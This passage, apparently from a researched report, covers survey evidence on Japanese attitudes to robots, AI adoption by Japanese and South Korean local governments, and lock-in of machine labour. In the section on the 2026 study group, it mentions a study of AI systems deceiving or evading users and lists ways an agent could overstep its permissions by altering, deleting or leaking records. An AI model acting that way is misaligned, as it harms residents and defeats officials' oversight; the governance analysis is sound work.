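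The study also has a problem with its sample. About half the respondents came from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these fans were more positive than the other respondents. They made up 60% of the Japanese respondents and 38% of the German ones, which may explain part of the gap between the two countries.

#### Reaction times

Japanese people might also give the answer they think a Japanese person ought to give. To get round this, MacDorman and colleagues combined a questionnaire with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort things into groups. A participant sees silhouettes of robots, humans, weapons and harmless objects, and presses one of two keys for each. Robots share a key with weapons in one round and with harmless objects in another. Someone who connects robots with weapons will be faster in the first round. A similar test used pleasant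 and unpleasant words.

The team emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. Since 95% of the Japanese participants were men, the fairest comparison is between the men of each country.

The Japanese men reported far more contact with robots, through reading, films, exhibitions and building them. They also said they liked robots a little more. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), they averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. On a scale of warmth towards robots from −5 to +5, the Japanese men averaged 0.94 and the Americans 0.42. In the sorting test for pleasant words, both groups scored −0.40, meaning they linked pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots. Both also linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more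 so.

The difference was only about half a point on a seven-point scale, despite Japan's reputation for robot mania. Professors are also not typical of either population. The sorting test is limited too, because it picks up associations people have absorbed from films and news as well as their own opinions. A person can link robots with weapons because of the *Terminator* films and still be glad to have a robot vacuum cleaner.

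*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) later found much the same pattern between Japanese and Dutch people. The Japanese were more positive when asked directly, but the implicit test showed no difference.

#### Familiarity

Experience with robots seems to make some people like them more and others like them less. In MacDorman and colleagues' survey, people who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them than people who knew something, probably because they were picturing film characters, while some of the others were picturing laboratory equipment. In the 2007 survey by Bartneck and colleagues, people who had played with an Aibo, which unlike most robots is built to be likeable, were less negative than those who had not. If Japanese people meet more robots of every kind, they may see more of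 both their appeal and their faults. That would fit a 2008 comparison of students in Japan, South Korea and the United States, summarised by Kureha, in which the Koreans and Americans had both positive and negative images of robots, while the Japanese had weaker images of either kind.

#### Robot care and AI

Researchers at Chiba University recently asked older people, their families, carers and robot developers in Japan about robots for care at home. Tokyo Healthcare University's *Are We Ready for Robot Caregivers?* sums up their answer as a cautious "Yes, if...". About 80% of users were willing to share personal data, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use*, but supporters of the robots wanted their privacy protected and a say in the design. The developers worried mainly about safety and privacy. The survey covered only Japan, so it cannot show whether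 Japanese people are more willing than others to accept care robots, but the conditions they attached are not what Tezuka's "quiet acceptance" would suggest.

None of these surveys measured trust in AI software, and there is little reason to expect the same answers. A program that screens job applicants has neither a face, like Astro Boy, nor an owner who handles it every day, like Kitano's tools. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 countries and found people in Japan among the least willing to trust AI systems. So a fondness for robots, if it exists, would not explain Japanese employers' use of AI in offices.

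### Souls without affection

Defenders of the cultural claim have some evidence on belief in souls, which surveys of attitudes to robots do not measure. Kureha, although a critic, distinguishes believing that an object has a soul from being friendly towards it, while techno-animism treats the two as one. In a 1999 survey, more Japanese students than British and Irish ones said that living and non-living things have life or a spirit. A 2020 comparison with American students found a similar difference over whether objects can have souls.

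But people who believe an object has a soul do not necessarily welcome it. Japanese folklore includes *tsukumogami*, old tools that come to life and may curse the people who used them. In a 2016 study of Japanese children who abused a robot, many saw it as humanlike rather than as a machine, but abused it anyway out of curiosity or for fun.

Defenders can also point to studies of humanlike robots, though the findings conflict. Kureha cites a 2014 comparison of students in which Japanese and European attitudes to robots in general were similarly positive, but the Japanese preferred humanoids more strongly. A 2015 comparison with Britain had a similar result, but in a 2017 online survey Americans were more comfortable around humanoids than Japanese people were. The best-known warning against making robots too human also came from Japan. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the "uncanny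 valley", the idea that a machine becomes eerie as it gets close to looking human. According to Robertson's *No Place for Robots* (2020), he offered it as a reason not to build such machines. But Mori also thought that robots could attain Buddha-nature.

Defenders of the claim that Japanese culture favours robots can point to people's explicit answers, and I expect this reply to matter most for policy. MacDorman and colleagues and Diana and colleagues both found Japanese people somewhat more positive when they had time to think. A daughter choosing a care home for her father also has time to think, so her questionnaire answers may predict her choice better than how fast she presses a key. But the difference is modest, was found mostly among students and professors, and is much smaller than the one the defenders set out to defend.

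### Who spreads the idea

Jennifer Robertson, whose *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* is cited above on immigration, thinks that the Japanese state and industry created much of the enthusiasm for robots that others credit to culture. Innovation 25, the plan with the fictional robot-owning family, promoted a "robotic lifestyle" and set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology, according to The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010). Officials hoped that household robots would free women to have more children. Robertson also criticises press releases and publicity videos that make real robots look as agile as fictional ones (University of Michigan's *Jennifer Robertson Publishes New Book on Robots, Gender, Family*). On this view, people outside Japan who see the videos mistake advertising for evidence of what Japanese people are like.

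The best example of such a campaign is the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, which drew more than 22 million visitors. Šabanović (2014) attended, and *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* describes about a hundred robots cleaning, guiding visitors, guarding buildings and minding children there. The economy ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a growth industry, and the robot industry's association and a government agency wrote special safety rules so that no accident would put the public off. The Robot Pavilion displayed *karakuri* dolls at its entrance and presented them as the robots' ancestors.

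Šabanović calls this an invented tradition, meaning a recent practice presented as an old one. The dolls had fallen into obscurity until the 1960s, when they resurfaced in answer to the charge that Japan copied foreign technology. Popular Japanese pictures of robots in the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from other countries. The seal robot Paro comes with a birth certificate, modelled on a family register, that gives its birthplace as Nanto City, where the factory is. The honorary register entry that struck Robertson may therefore owe as much to pride in a local product as to any belief that it has a soul.

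#### Animism as an explanation

The anthropologist Fabio Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, objects to using animism as an explanation. He regards techno-animism as a belief about what other people believe. MacDorman and colleagues had noticed the same thing in interviews, where Japanese researchers often attributed Japan's acceptance of robots to Shinto animism, but none admitted to believing in it. Gygi also doubts that an ancient, gentle Shinto ever existed. Historians know little about early Shinto, and he traces the popular picture of it to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s seeking the roots of national identity.

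The examples tend to look weaker when examined closely. Factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s, but the ceremonies stopped as robots became common, and Gygi found this in the same article where Geraci credits Shinto. Other scholars used a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery to illustrate Shinto ideas, but the robot was Buddhist. Its makers said that it never forgot an anniversary and cost mourners nothing.

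Gygi agrees that people treat machines as alive, but he thinks this happens through particular encounters, and not only in Japan. When one Aibo tore a hole in a paper screen, its owner put this down to a mischievous personality, though a developer would have blamed the sensor. At a dance show in London in 2017, the audience cooed whenever the small robots fell over. People sometimes like a machine because it isn't a person. At one event, a disabled visitor wept with relief because ASUNA, an android, looked at them steadily and could not judge them.

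The same criticism applies to Robertson. In 2010 she wrote that robots are living things within the Shinto universe, which is close to Geraci's view. Shibe and Tebble, in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, note that her book sometimes generalises about "the Japanese". Officials could be exploiting the idea that the Japanese have an affinity for robots even if that idea is partly true.

Gygi also sees an old stereotype in this idea. In the 1980s, when Japanese exports alarmed Americans and Europeans, foreign commentators compared the Japanese themselves to industrial robots, rule-bound and all alike. Thirty years later they praised the Japanese as friendly animists who make no distinction between humans and machines. Both descriptions assume that the Japanese are closer to machines than other people are. Kureha adds that some Japanese writers use the idea to flatter their own country, much as others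 claim that Japan has always lived in harmony with nature, despite centuries of heavy logging. This history does not make the claim false, though, and the small gaps in the surveys are better evidence against it.

### South Korea

South Korean factories have more than twice as many robots per worker as Japanese ones, and South Korea has no Shinto. More than a quarter of South Koreans were Christian in the 2015 census, compared with about 1% of people in Japan. If Christian unease about humanlike machines held back automation, South Korea should have fewer robots per worker than Japan. Germany, where Christianity shaped the culture for over a thousand years, also had more robots per worker than Japan in 2022.

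This shows that a country does not need Shinto to fill its factories with robots. It is weaker evidence against Okuno's version, which credits Buddhism and covers all of East Asia, because South Korea shares Japan's Buddhist and Confucian past. But the outlook Okuno describes does not follow the expected pattern either. In a 2015 comparison that Kureha cites, Koreans tended to see nature as a partner to live alongside, while the Japanese, like the Americans, tended to see it as scenery. Nor have South Koreans accepted robots without objection. Hyundai's union, for example, refused to admit Atlas without an agreement.

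Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude Japan from their main results on ageing and robots, and still find that countries with older populations bought more robots. So in manufacturing, the effect of scarce workers does not depend on anything peculiar to Japan. Culture may still explain some of the variation that ageing does not, but so may the size of a country's car industry.

Robot density counts factory machines, so it doesn't measure how willing people are to be cared for by robots. A carmaker can install a welding robot whether or not anyone likes it, but a care robot that touches people needs their cooperation. Even a modest difference in attitudes could therefore affect the use of care robots in Japan or South Korea. Existing surveys mostly asked people who were decades away from needing help. A fair test would compare how old people in several countries respond to the same machine when it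 lifts or bathes them, though few robots can do either yet.

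## AI in the town halls of depopulating Japan and South Korea

Japanese law requires municipalities to register residents, collect taxes, assess who needs long-term care and maintain roads, however few people live or want to work there. A town hall that is short of staff therefore cannot close, as a shop with no successor can, or serve fewer residents, as a care home can. Some of the work it might hand to AI also consists of decisions about people's rights.

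### Fewer staff and more duties

A municipality's duties do not shrink along with its population. According to the 2025 panel at Japan's internal affairs ministry (総務省), the number of people with certified care needs rose from 2.56 million in March 2001 to 6.94 million in March 2023. Each certification requires a home visit, a doctor's opinion and a decision by a panel of specialists. A town that loses residents also still has the same length of pipe, and the roads and pipes built during the years of rapid growth are wearing out. The share of Japan's bridges that are at least 50 years old will rise from 30% in 2020 to 75% by 2040. The share of water mains past their legal service life of 40 years will rise from 24% to 69% in the two decades to March 2043.

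Small municipalities also receive so few consumer complaints, and inspect so few care providers, that their staff never build up experience. In some places, general clerks write the specifications for road repairs but have trouble judging whether what they have written is right.

The number of local government employees fell from about 3.28 million in 1994 to about 2.74 million in 2018, largely because of mergers and deliberate savings, and has since risen to about 2.8 million, according to the ministry's yearly count. But the largest age group, the second baby boomers, will be retiring around 2040. The panel expects the shortage, which now mainly affects specialists, to spread to ordinary clerks by then.

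Municipalities also have more trouble recruiting specialists than clerks. Nearly half of those in the survey described earlier got almost no applicants for technical posts. For local government jobs as a whole, about 4.6 people sat the entrance exams in fiscal 2023 for each one who passed, which was the lowest ratio in decades but still let employers choose among candidates.

Japan may have too many clerks by 2040, even if some rural town halls cannot find any. The ministry's reference papers include an economy ministry projection in which AI, robots and retraining prevent any large overall shortage of workers that year, while about 4.4 million office workers become surplus.

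### The plan for half the staff

In July 2018 a study group at the ministry published *自治体戦略2040構想研究会 第二次報告*, its second report on local government in 2040. The group started from the fall in births to about 950,000 in 2017, less than half the yearly number when the second baby boomers were born. It concluded that local governments needed to be able to do their job with half their staff. It said AI and robots should take over every clerical task they could handle, leaving staff to plan policy and deal with residents directly. The figure of one half is similar to the fall in births, and the group did not derive it from the hours machines might save.

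The group also wanted a law to standardise municipal software and a legal framework for neighbouring municipalities to run services together. Prefectures would support places with no large city nearby. The group expected 28 municipalities to have fewer than 500 people by 2040, compared with seven before the mergers of the 2000s. It also saw the shortage as an opportunity, comparing it to the way Japan built new factories after wartime destruction. In December 2024 a project team in Sagamihara, near Tokyo, cited the half-staff goal as background to its own proposals for using AI.

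In *自治体戦略2040構想研究会報告について*, the local government researcher Akira Imai (今井, 2018) disputed both the plan and how the ministry had produced it. The ministry's study group met in private, and its published minutes do not identify speakers. The advisory council that would turn the ideas into law first met two days after the report came out. The senior official in charge of the group had also published similar proposals while it was still meeting. Reiko Oyama, a member of the council, found it odd that the government was responding to low births, which she considered a failure of national policy, by reorganising local government.

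Imai called the idea of halving the staff an illusion. Computers had removed repetitive work, but officials had to type documents that typists used to handle and answer more enquiries from residents and ministries. He expected AI to create similar work, since somebody has to monitor it. He also thought municipalities should treat AI as a human rights question before using it in administration, because a system that sorts people into groups can shut out the weakest.

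His other objection was about self-government. Municipalities modify their software because national rules change almost every year and they run their own schemes. He predicted that forcing them onto standard systems would create more work and leave them less free to respond to local needs.

The evidence since then partly supports Imai. A law on standard systems followed in 2021. According to the minutes of the ministry's new study group, a participant complained in July 2026 that the government had put the deadline first, that national and local officials had coordinated poorly and that costs had risen. Local government also employs slightly more people than it did in 2018. But Imai based his argument on the history of computers as tools that clerks operate. This history is a weak guide because an AI system that completes a procedure by itself could save more labour than those tools did.

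Some local leaders now want more standardisation. In June 2026 the mayor of Ichinomiya, a city in Aichi Prefecture, said he feared that municipalities would each develop their own AI and later have to standardise it at great expense, as they had with earlier software. He wondered whether the ministry might build one system for all of them. A shared system would ease the burden on small towns but give their councils less say over how town halls treat people.

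### Who uses AI so far

As of October 2025, 74% of Japan's local governments used AI in some form, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026). That figure includes older programs that classify data or make predictions. The ministry's surveys count generative AI separately:

| Local governments using generative AI | End of 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
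| Prefectures (47) | 87.2% | 100% |
| Large designated cities (20) | 90.0% | 100% |
| Other municipalities (1,721) | 29.9% | 45.6% |

The local governments with the most staff adopted AI first. If a shortage of people were the main reason for adoption, small towns would be ahead. Small towns lack the people to choose, buy and supervise the software, a problem experts raised in the Japanese internal affairs ministry's *自治体におけるAIの利用に関するワーキンググループ（第３回）議事概要* (2025). Rules for staff have also lagged. By October 2025, 853 of Japan's 1,788 local governments had guidelines on generative AI, up from 359 at the end of 2023, and 737 had not started writing any.

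The ministry's main paper for its 2026 study group describes what some of these tools have done:

- Saitama City used about 1,500 staff hours to allocate nursery places among several thousand children. A program that follows fixed rules does it in well under an hour.
- Toyota City had planned a five-year search for leaks in its water pipes. Software that analyses satellite images finished the job in about seven months, and crews found more than three times as many leaks as in earlier surveys.
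- In Chiba Prefecture, welfare offices that use AI to transcribe and summarise interviews spend 22.1% less time on each record.

Local governments reported these results themselves, and ministries tend to publicise successes. The savings also vary with the type of work. The Saitama program took over a huge sorting task that had clear rules, while the Chiba system helps with one part of a conversation that a person still has to hold.

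AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own after an instruction, were rare in October 2025 outside a few trials. Osaka City has tested them on employees' commuting claims and estimates they could cut the time spent on these by up to 40%. Kyoto Prefecture has three agents check each invoice separately, one as the department that ordered the goods, one as the accounts office and one as the auditors. Staff check less when the agents agree, and look at the point in dispute when they don't.

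Agreement between the three agents is useful evidence only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly passed 5% of bad invoices and their errors were independent, all three would pass about one bad invoice in 8,000. If they ran on the same language model and misread the same clause in the same way, all three could pass close to one in 20.

### The 2026 study group on agents

In July 2026 the ministry set up a study group to decide how local governments should use such systems. 総務省's *地方自治体におけるAIトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（自治体AX研究会）* (2026) sets out its remit. The group has ten members, among them legal scholars, a lawyer and officials from four municipalities, and like its 2018 predecessor it meets in private. Alongside it, Hamamatsu is running a trial on resident registration, and Kobe is running one on applications for public assistance, Japan's last-resort benefit. Staff and consultants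 shadow officials, break each procedure into tasks and work out which ones AI could do. They will then judge whether the same tools would suit other procedures, such as care insurance or child allowance.

The ministry distinguishes two kinds of agent. A workflow agent follows steps set in advance, so officials can test each step. An autonomous agent receives a goal and decides on the steps itself. The ministry suggests workflow agents for routine applications and autonomous agents for work that crosses departments.

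#### Authority

Ordinary software limits which files each official can open and leaves sensible use of them to the official. An autonomous agent makes its own plan, so access limits alone don't determine what it will do with the files, and very strict limits would stop it from being useful. The ministry therefore wants rules on which actions an agent may take as well as which data it may see.

Its paper lists three ways that an agent could go wrong with the permissions it has. It could collect information that a human official would see was irrelevant, change or delete records for a purpose nobody intended, or accidentally publish data by sending it to an outside service. The matching safeguards are data rules, monitoring, and control of outside connections. The paper also cites a British study that found 698 incidents related to AI systems deceiving or evading their users in more than 180,000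 records of AI use posted on X. People choose what to post there, so the study is better evidence that such incidents happen than of how common they are.

Local officials told the group that no municipality could settle these limits alone and asked for national guidance, according to *自治体のAI、「三層分離」とどう両立 総務省研究会が今後の論点を提示* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 report on the group's third meeting on 4 November 2026.

#### Logs and accountability

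Participants want a record of whose instruction an agent was following, what information it consulted, how it reached its conclusion and what it then did. The group has also discussed reproducibility, meaning that the same facts should produce the same decision. Language models can give different answers to the same question. If two families in the same circumstances got different answers, a log would show the difference but might not explain it.

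When an authority refuses an application, it normally has to give reasons. A ministry inquiry in fiscal 2023 concluded that officials had to stay involved in such decisions as long as AI could not give adequate reasons. The 2026 paper still lists as open questions who is responsible for what an agent does and how its actions relate to the legal powers of the authority using it.

One participant's opinion in the November papers was that no AI had yet directly made an official decision affecting residents' rights. The participant may have meant only their own city, and the claim depends on what counts as making a decision. In Saitama, a program assigns children to nursery places. If the city then issues the decision in its own name, an official has formally made it, although the software chose the places. The same participant gave nursery places as an example of a decision whose criteria a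 city must be able to explain to parents. Fixed rules are easier to explain than a language model's output, so Saitama's program could meet that requirement more easily than an AI agent could.

#### Checking every case

Participants also complained that if staff had to check every case, AI would not save enough time. Suppose a city registers 5,000 new arrivals a year and each one takes a clerk 20 minutes. That is about 1,670 hours, or nearly one full-time post. If an agent does the work and a clerk checks each case for 12 minutes, the city saves about 670 hours and still needs most of the post. If the clerk checks only one case in ten, the city saves about 1,570 hours, but no official has looked at the records of 4,500 people. If the agent got 1% of cases wrong, it would make 50 errors a year, and how many the clerk caught would depend on how well the city chose which cases to check.

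Some companies have people review only the cases that involve large sums of money or where the system's confidence is low. One participant suggested that AI systems might audit each other. This would save staff time, but somebody would still have to be accountable for both systems.

A village with 50 arrivals a year spends only about 17 hours registering them, so even a perfect AI agent would save almost no staff time there. Villages are short of people who know how to do many different things. The lone clerk described earlier, who runs a village's water supply among other jobs, would gain more from software that explained a pump fault than from software that processed forms quickly. The trials in Hamamatsu and Kobe are testing whether AI reduces work in large cities, so their results may be of little use to such villages.

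#### The separated networks

The agent also needs access to the records. In 2015, after personal data leaked from the Japan Pension Service, the ministry told municipalities to divide their systems into three zones. The first holds resident registers and tax and social security records. It cannot normally communicate with the other two, and staff cannot copy its data onto a USB stick. The second is for internal business such as accounts, on a network that only government bodies use. The third is for web browsing and email.

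The ministry has since allowed looser versions under conditions, but in most municipalities staff still work on computers that are cut off from the internet. Commercial AI models usually run in data centres outside the town hall. An agent in the third zone can reach the model but cannot read the resident register, and an agent in the first can read the register but cannot reach the model.

Security rules let municipalities put even resident registers on government-approved cloud services if they control access and encrypt the data. An expert in the ministry's 2025 working group pointed out that officials may read the rules on confidential data more strictly than the state does. A municipality could also connect privately to a closed cloud service or run a model on its own servers. Its own servers would keep the data in the building, but a small town would have to buy and maintain them, and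 updating the model would take extra work. Participants in the 2026 group said that years of adding AI to the separated networks had strained the design, and some want a national plan for security that accounts for AI from the start. Many existing systems also lack an interface that would let an AI agent operate them.

The group was due to discuss the trials in December 2026 and agents in February 2027. It plans an interim summary around March and, according to Jiji Press, aims to publish its final report around summer 2027.

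### A change of address, step by step

The ministry uses moving house as its main example of what an autonomous agent might do. A resident would tell the municipality's agent the new address and ask it to deal with everything that follows. The ministry has published only an outline, so the account below also draws on the existing procedure and the safeguards that participants have proposed.

Suppose a woman moves from Kobe to Hamamatsu with her eight-year-old daughter.

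1. **She reports the move.** The law gives her 14 days after moving in. She types her new address, and the agent opens a case and records the time and her exact words. Hamamatsu's officials told the study group that missing entries are not a problem there, because staff already fill in the forms for visitors. The difficulty is finding out what people want. If she moves in with her mother, for example, she has to say whether they form one household or two, and this can affect health insurance bills and benefits. An agent that takes down an address correctly can still miss the question.
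2. **The agent checks her identity.** It could read her national identity card and compare her face with the photo. The log should show which check it used and the result. Municipalities run these checks differently, so a system that works in Hamamatsu may not suit another town. If the match fails, an official has to take over.
3. **It checks the contents.** The agent compares her notice with the information from Kobe and looks for similar past cases. A table in the ministry's paper pencils in automatic approval by AI for this step. For child allowance, the same table has AI do a first screening and an official confirm the result. If the city keeps human approval for address changes too, it runs into the problem of checking every case.
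4. **It updates the register.** At present an official accepts the notice and enters the new record. An agent would need permission to write in the most protected zone. The log should contain the old entry, the new one, the rule it applied and the name of the official who approved it, if there was one. An error here spreads, because other departments rely on the register.
5. **It notifies other offices.** The agent tells Kobe that she has arrived, and then starts on health insurance, child allowance and a school place. The ministry warns that an agent could finish several later steps before a person has finished approving an earlier one. It would be safer to hold those steps until the official has approved the entry. There is also a legal difficulty. Privacy law limits what authorities may do with personal data beyond the purpose for which they hold it. One participant suggested defining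 the purpose by events in a person's life, such as a move, instead of by each procedure.
6. **It tells her that everything is done.** If the agent overlooked the child allowance, she might not find out until the money failed to arrive. She has to apply soon after the move, normally within 15 days, or she can lose a month's payment. The log could show that the agent was at fault, but there is no agreed answer yet on whether the city, the software supplier or the woman herself bears the loss.

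The worst failure could happen even if every step worked as designed. Suppose she has left a violent husband. Municipalities can restrict access to domestic abuse victims' records so that an abuser cannot trace them. If the agent used its permissions to send a routine letter about the family's insurance to the old address, and the letter named Hamamatsu, it would put her in danger. Human clerks have made similar mistakes, but a clerk who had spoken to her might have noticed that she was frightened, and an agent handling thousands of moves could repeat the error whenever the same circumstances arose. A city could reduce the risk by stopping every automatic step when such a restriction is on file, but this would not protect somebody who had not yet applied for one.

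Imai described how small town halls already handle this kind of case. A resident walks into a room of about fifty staff and speaks to someone they know, who calls over whichever colleagues are needed. The resident gets everything done in one visit without an agent. This works because the office is small and well staffed enough for people to know each other's jobs. The ministry made its plan because town halls are losing those staff.

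### South Korea's AI phone calls

In October 2021 South Korea's interior ministry designated 89 of the country's 226 cities, counties and districts as depopulation areas. It ranked places on eight measures, including ageing, population density, the net movement of young people and the share of its budget a local government raises itself. Most of a ten-year fund worth one trillion won a year goes to these areas.

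Local governments find it hard to check on old people who live alone, especially in rural counties where homes are far apart, and many now use AI phone calls for this. A general lack of applicants is a smaller problem. About ten people applied for each place in the 2024 examination for the lowest grade of local official.

CareCall, from the internet company Naver, is one of the best-studied AI calling services. Naver first tried it in a district of Busan in 2021. A language model phones people regularly, asks about meals, sleep and health, and responds to whatever else they bring up. Human operators monitor the calls and follow up if someone does not answer or mentions a problem.

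*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI Leveraging Large Language Models for Public Health Intervention* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) draws on focus group observations and interviews with users, operators and developers, 34 people in all. The chatbot's calls gave operators a fuller picture of each person's life, reduced the workload of public health staff and eased some users' loneliness. But users expected things the system could not do, such as arranging help from social services, and the developers found it hard to make an open-ended chatbot cover the topics each local government wanted. The chatbot also did not remember earlier calls, which some users found impersonal.

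Naver then added long-term memory to the chatbot. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,252 call logs and interviewed nine users for *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure with Large Language Model-Driven Chatbots for Public Health Intervention*. People told the chatbot more about their health when it remembered them, and found it more familiar. Memory worked less well with chronic illness, and it raised worries about privacy. Both studies give good evidence of what the calls are like for the people involved, but neither compared them with calls or visits from a person, so they cannot show whether AI finds more people in trouble or finds them sooner.

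CareCall fills an empty role where nobody made such contact before, but where an official used to phone or visit, it replaces part of that contact and frees the official for other work. Either way, a person still has to respond when something is wrong, so the number of staff limits how much good the calls can do.

#### When the data finds someone and the office does not

Since 2015, a national system in South Korea has combined signs of hardship, such as unpaid health insurance premiums and cut-off electricity, to find households that may need help. It sends their names to local offices to follow up. In 2024, the welfare ministry began using AI phone calls to make first contact with some of these households.

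In August 2022 a mother and her two adult daughters were found dead in Suwon, a large city near Seoul, after long illness and debt. Their unpaid insurance premiums had already alerted the authorities. But they had never registered their move to Suwon, so an official went to their old address in the neighbouring city of Hwaseong and found that they did not live there. No one traced them in time. An AI call would also have failed if they had not answered the phone. The government then added more kinds of data to the system, so staff have more households to contact.

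#### Rules for automated decisions

South Korea has gone further than Japan in writing rules for fully automated government decisions. Under the Framework Act on Administration of 2021, an authority may use a fully automated system, including AI, to make an official decision only if a statute provides for it and the decision involves no discretion. Registering a correct change of address might qualify, but judging whether a family is poor enough to need special help usually would not.

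Since March 2024, South Korea's privacy law has let people refuse some fully automated decisions and ask for an explanation of others. These rights do not cover automated official decisions allowed by the 2021 General Act on Public Administration, so a resident would have to challenge those through ordinary appeals. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires measures such as human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which can include systems that decide who qualifies for public services.

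The 2021 rule applies only to fully automated decisions. If an agent prepares 200 benefit decisions a day and an official approves each one in ten seconds, a person has formally made them all, so the rule does not cover them. An office with enough staff could examine the decisions properly, but one that bought the agent because it lacked staff would be tempted to approve them unread. This temptation is likely to be strongest in depopulating counties.

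## Why dependence on machine labour can be hard to reverse

An office that regrets approving its AI's decisions unread could in principle turn the system off and hire clerks again. Some companies have made similar reversals. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026). But Klarna changed course within about two years, when plenty of people could still do the job. After fifteen years without clerks, a town hall may find that nobody there remembers the work and that few people apply to learn it.

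### The theory of lock-in

Economists developed the theory of lock-in by studying technologies that compete for users. W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to choose one side, everybody moves to it, even if the other side is better, and paying a few drivers to switch would not change the outcome.

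Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates Arthur's model with numbers. Some buyers value technology A two points more than technology B, and others value B two points more than A. Every ten adoptions add one point to a technology's value. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the buyers who prefer B choose A, and the gap grows with each purchase. When A leads by 25, a one-point subsidy for B would still bring those buyers back, but when A leads by 60, the subsidy would have to be more than four points.

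Arthur thought that real cases were usually simpler. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, build skills and equipment around it, and keep it when conditions change. A town that bought AI because no one applied to be a clerk would be in this position if births or immigration later recovered.

Some technologies get more expensive as they spread, and these tend to share the market instead of taking all of it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which costs more once the best dam sites are gone. Machine labour partly fits this pattern. Software gets cheaper per user as more people use it, but employers usually automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to hand over. People and machines may therefore work side by side for a long time in jobs with many tasks that are hard to automate, such as care, although better AI will reduce the number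 of such tasks.

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why typists still used a keyboard that its inventor had arranged to stop the letters of an early typewriter from jamming. Later machines did not jam, but by then schools were teaching touch typing on QWERTY keyboards. David attributed the lock-in to three conditions: keyboards and typists' training had to match, each new user made the system more useful to the others, and typists could not easily get back the time they had spent learning. Machines were becoming cheap to change, but typists were still expensive to retrain, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists. With AI the opposite could happen, because an office with a working system and no trained people would find it easier to fit the work to the system.

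#### When going back is worth it

An institution returns to human labour only if the total gain over the years it cares about exceeds the one-off cost of switching. For a yearly gain G, a period of T years and a switching cost S, the condition is G × T > S. If the institution discounts future gains at a yearly rate r, the condition becomes G × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r > S.

Suppose an office has given 30 posts to AI. Returning them to people would cost 300 million yen, or 10 million per post, for recruitment, training, desks and a period of running both systems. After wages, the office would gain 20 million yen a year from fewer errors and lower software fees. Over 20 years the gains add up to 400 million yen, more than the cost, so the office goes back to human workers. But if it discounts future gains by 3% a year, they are worth about 298 million yen, slightly less than the cost, and it stays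 with AI. A mayor who considers only the gains within a four-year term would count 80 million yen against the same 300 million yen cost.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis used the same reasoning against David, arguing that staying put is the efficient choice if changing costs more than it gains. They also doubted that switching keyboards would gain much. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis considered those experiments unreliable and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6%. A carmaker that cannot easily return to welding by hand may likewise have little reason to do so.

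But the condition can hold for a society without holding for whoever makes the decision. Britain's railways used small, outdated coal wagons until the middle of the 20th century. Replacing them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, according to research that Puffert cites. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law made railways carry them at set rates or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the wagons had been replaced. A remedy came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. A town hall could be stuck for a similar reason, because it would have to pay the wages of a person at the counter, even though its residents might gain a great deal from having one there again.

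### Restaffing an office

The condition includes only a one-time cost for an office to return to human workers, but in a country short of workers, returning also takes time.

Suppose an office of 60 has let 30 posts pass to AI as their holders retired, and now wants people in them again. It can recruit three people a year and loses one to retirement, so it gains two a year and needs 15 years. Over that time it has to hire 45 people to end up with 30 more. Small changes in recruitment make a large difference:

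| People the office can recruit | Time to restore 30 posts |
|---|---|
| 3 a year | 15 years |
| 2 a year | 30 years |
| 3 in the first year, then 2% fewer each year | about 20 years |
| 3 in the first year, then 4% fewer each year | never |

In the last case, the office regains about 23 posts in 27 years, then loses more people than it recruits. A 4% decline is realistic for an office that hires only new graduates. Japanese births fell by about 4% a year between 2017 and 2025, and those children will reach working age in the late 2030s and 2040s. The table assumes the office relies on this one shrinking source, though it could also hire older people or migrants.

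The delay also reduces the gain from switching back. If the 20 million yen a year arrives in proportion to the posts restored, the first 20 years bring in about 250 million yen instead of 400 million. That is less than the 300 million yen it costs to switch, so an office that would have switched back if it could do so at once stays with AI. If a recruit needs three years to become competent, an office that does switch back will depend on AI for some of the work for 18 years.

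### Skills without practice

Whether the 30 people who stayed could teach the recruits depends on how well they remember the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and AI software can mark possible ones on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

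*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review that reports these figures, found no other direct evidence that doctors' unaided work gets worse after they use AI. The study behind the figures was not randomised, and differences in patients or seasons might explain part of the fall. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

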